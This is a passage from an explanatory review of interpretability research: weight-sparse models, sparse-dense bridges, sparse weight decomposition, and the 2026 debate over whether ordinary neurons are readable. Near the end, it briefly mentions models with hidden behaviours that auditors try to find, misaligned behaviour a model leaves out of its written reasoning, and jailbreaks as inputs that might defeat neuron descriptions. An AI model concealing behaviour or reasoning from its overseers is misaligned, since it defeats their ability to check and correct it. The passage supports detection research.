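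The startup Guide Labs makes only the last step of its model interpretable. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before predicting a token, the model expresses its internal state as a combination of about 33,000 concepts that people defined in advance, about 100,000 that it learned in training, and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. Each concept raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens by a known amount, so a user can list the concepts behind a prediction, or strengthen or suppress one of them. According to the company, concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to each prediction, and the model performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data.

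This kind of readability covers every prediction the model makes, whereas researchers have explained weight-sparse models only on a few tasks. But it is much shallower. A user can learn that the concept of legal advice influenced a word, but not why the model activated that concept, because ordinary dense layers compute it. Unwanted behaviour could also depend on the remainder, which has no labels.

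### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

A readable model could also help people understand a stronger dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this with bridges, which convert the activations of a dense model into those of a weight-sparse model and back. The dense model is already trained, and the sparse model and the bridges learn together:

1. The program runs the same text through both models. Before each attention or MLP block, an encoder predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and a decoder does the reverse. Training reduces the errors of both.
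2. The program also switches models partway through. For example, it runs three blocks of the dense model, converts the activations, and finishes in the sparse model. Training makes the predictions of these mixed runs match those of the dense model.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, and each can come from either model, so there are 256 possible combinations. The researchers trained only on runs that switch between models once, to approximate training on all 256.

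The researchers then used the sparse model to change the dense model's behaviour. One channel in the sparse model distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They measured how its value differs between the two cases, and used the bridge to turn this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when the string had opened with a double one. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, although the effect was weaker.

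These tests suggest that some channels in the sparse model correspond to information the dense model uses. But they cover only two channels, which the researchers chose by hand, and a dense model with only four layers. The dense model could also respond as expected while computing its answer by different steps.

Bridges let researchers train a sparse model on only some kinds of text, which limits the extra compute that sparse weights require. They don't eliminate the extra compute, because the sparse model still has to reproduce what the dense model does. If a sparse model needs 100 times as much compute per token but trains on 1% as much text, training it takes about as much compute as training the dense model did.

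Another method extracts sparse connections from a finished model without training a second one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. Each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so people can trace it much like a neuron in a weight-sparse model. The product *AB* can still be dense, so it can approximate *W*.

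In GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, this method found circuits with fewer connections than competing methods found at the same accuracy. It also needed less than 1% as much data as the methods that train a replacement. But in the Qwen models, the researchers replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in the smallest GPT-2, where they had to retrain the nonzero values because small errors add up across layers.

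This method is attractive on hardware grounds because a developer can keep running the dense model at full speed and use the sparse copy only for analysis. But the copy only approximates the dense model, so its circuits may miss whatever the copy fails to reproduce.

### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Interpreting ordinary neurons directly would take fewer resources than any of these methods. Most researchers thought this was impractical because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each one. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts.

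In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. By that count, roughly 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

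Cammarata thinks that neurons that seem to mix concepts have usually spread from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested the claim more systematically on a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the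 comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out.

A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the researchers thought could be repaired. So the descriptions are fairly good for strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model's output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in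 at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Such results may also partly explain why dense neurons scored low in the Sparse Transformer experiment, which tested only whether descriptions predict when a neuron fires. But another result from Korznikov and colleagues supports the older view. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. This shows that a network forced to compress many concepts can mix them, though a dense model trained directly on text may organise its neurons differently.

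*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply to Goodfire, examined how many neurons a model uses at once in 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. It measured how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. The table gives the results for dense models.

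| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold. The Sparse Transformer, a far weaker model, uses at most 40 neurons per token, 8 in each of its five layers.

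This means that understanding everything a large model does on one token would require following hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect label. It does not refute the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Some of the increase may also come from the test itself. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and therefore a stricter limit.

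The study also questions whether Goodfire's sparsity figure applies to the whole model, because Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model sends each expert similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, but designs such as MoE-X and Monet need the same check.

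Safety work also depends on how neurons behave on unusual text. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether Goodfire's descriptions still hold for gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that cause dangerous behaviour.

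Even if neurons were readable, the connections between them would still be hard to follow. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that neurons should have little superposition, partly because too much of it would create noise. But Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers. If so, one channel may carry parts of many concepts, and the weights that connect a neuron to it will be hard to interpret individually. Sparse weights address this by letting each neuron read from and write to only a few channels.

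### How the value of sparse weights depends on the outcome

If neurons in ordinary models prove readable, even on unusual inputs, few developers will pay 100 times as much for a weight-sparse model. Sparse weights would then matter mainly where someone needs to check every step of a computation, because labelling each neuron is not enough to do so. Neurons in ordinary models are already useful for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models.

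If the descriptions fail on unusual inputs, models that are readable by design become more valuable. Developers would still have reason to try wide layers with few active neurons first, because these run on existing chips at perhaps 3 to 6 times the cost of a dense model. Sparse weights would be worth their higher cost only if they made behaviour much easier to trace at the same loss. No one appears to have compared the two designs on the same data with the same test of circuits. The comparison would be cheap, because developers have released small models of both kinds.

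If bridges between sparse and dense models worked, weight-sparse models would be useful for explaining how dense models handle particular topics, even if sparse models never became competitive. These narrow uses would create some demand for sparse kernels, but probably not for new chips.

Small readable models are useful for testing interpretability tools whichever side is right about dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues know exactly what each neuron in their model contributes, so they could check how well two common tools recover it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, sparse autoencoders scored 0.47 on average. Transcoders, which learn to imitate a whole MLP block, scored 0.71. Researchers who use these tools on dense models can't check the results this way, because they don't already know what each neuron contributes.

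*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down completely into understandable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Weight-sparse models best serve the older aim, so they may attract less funding even if the technical obstacles shrink.
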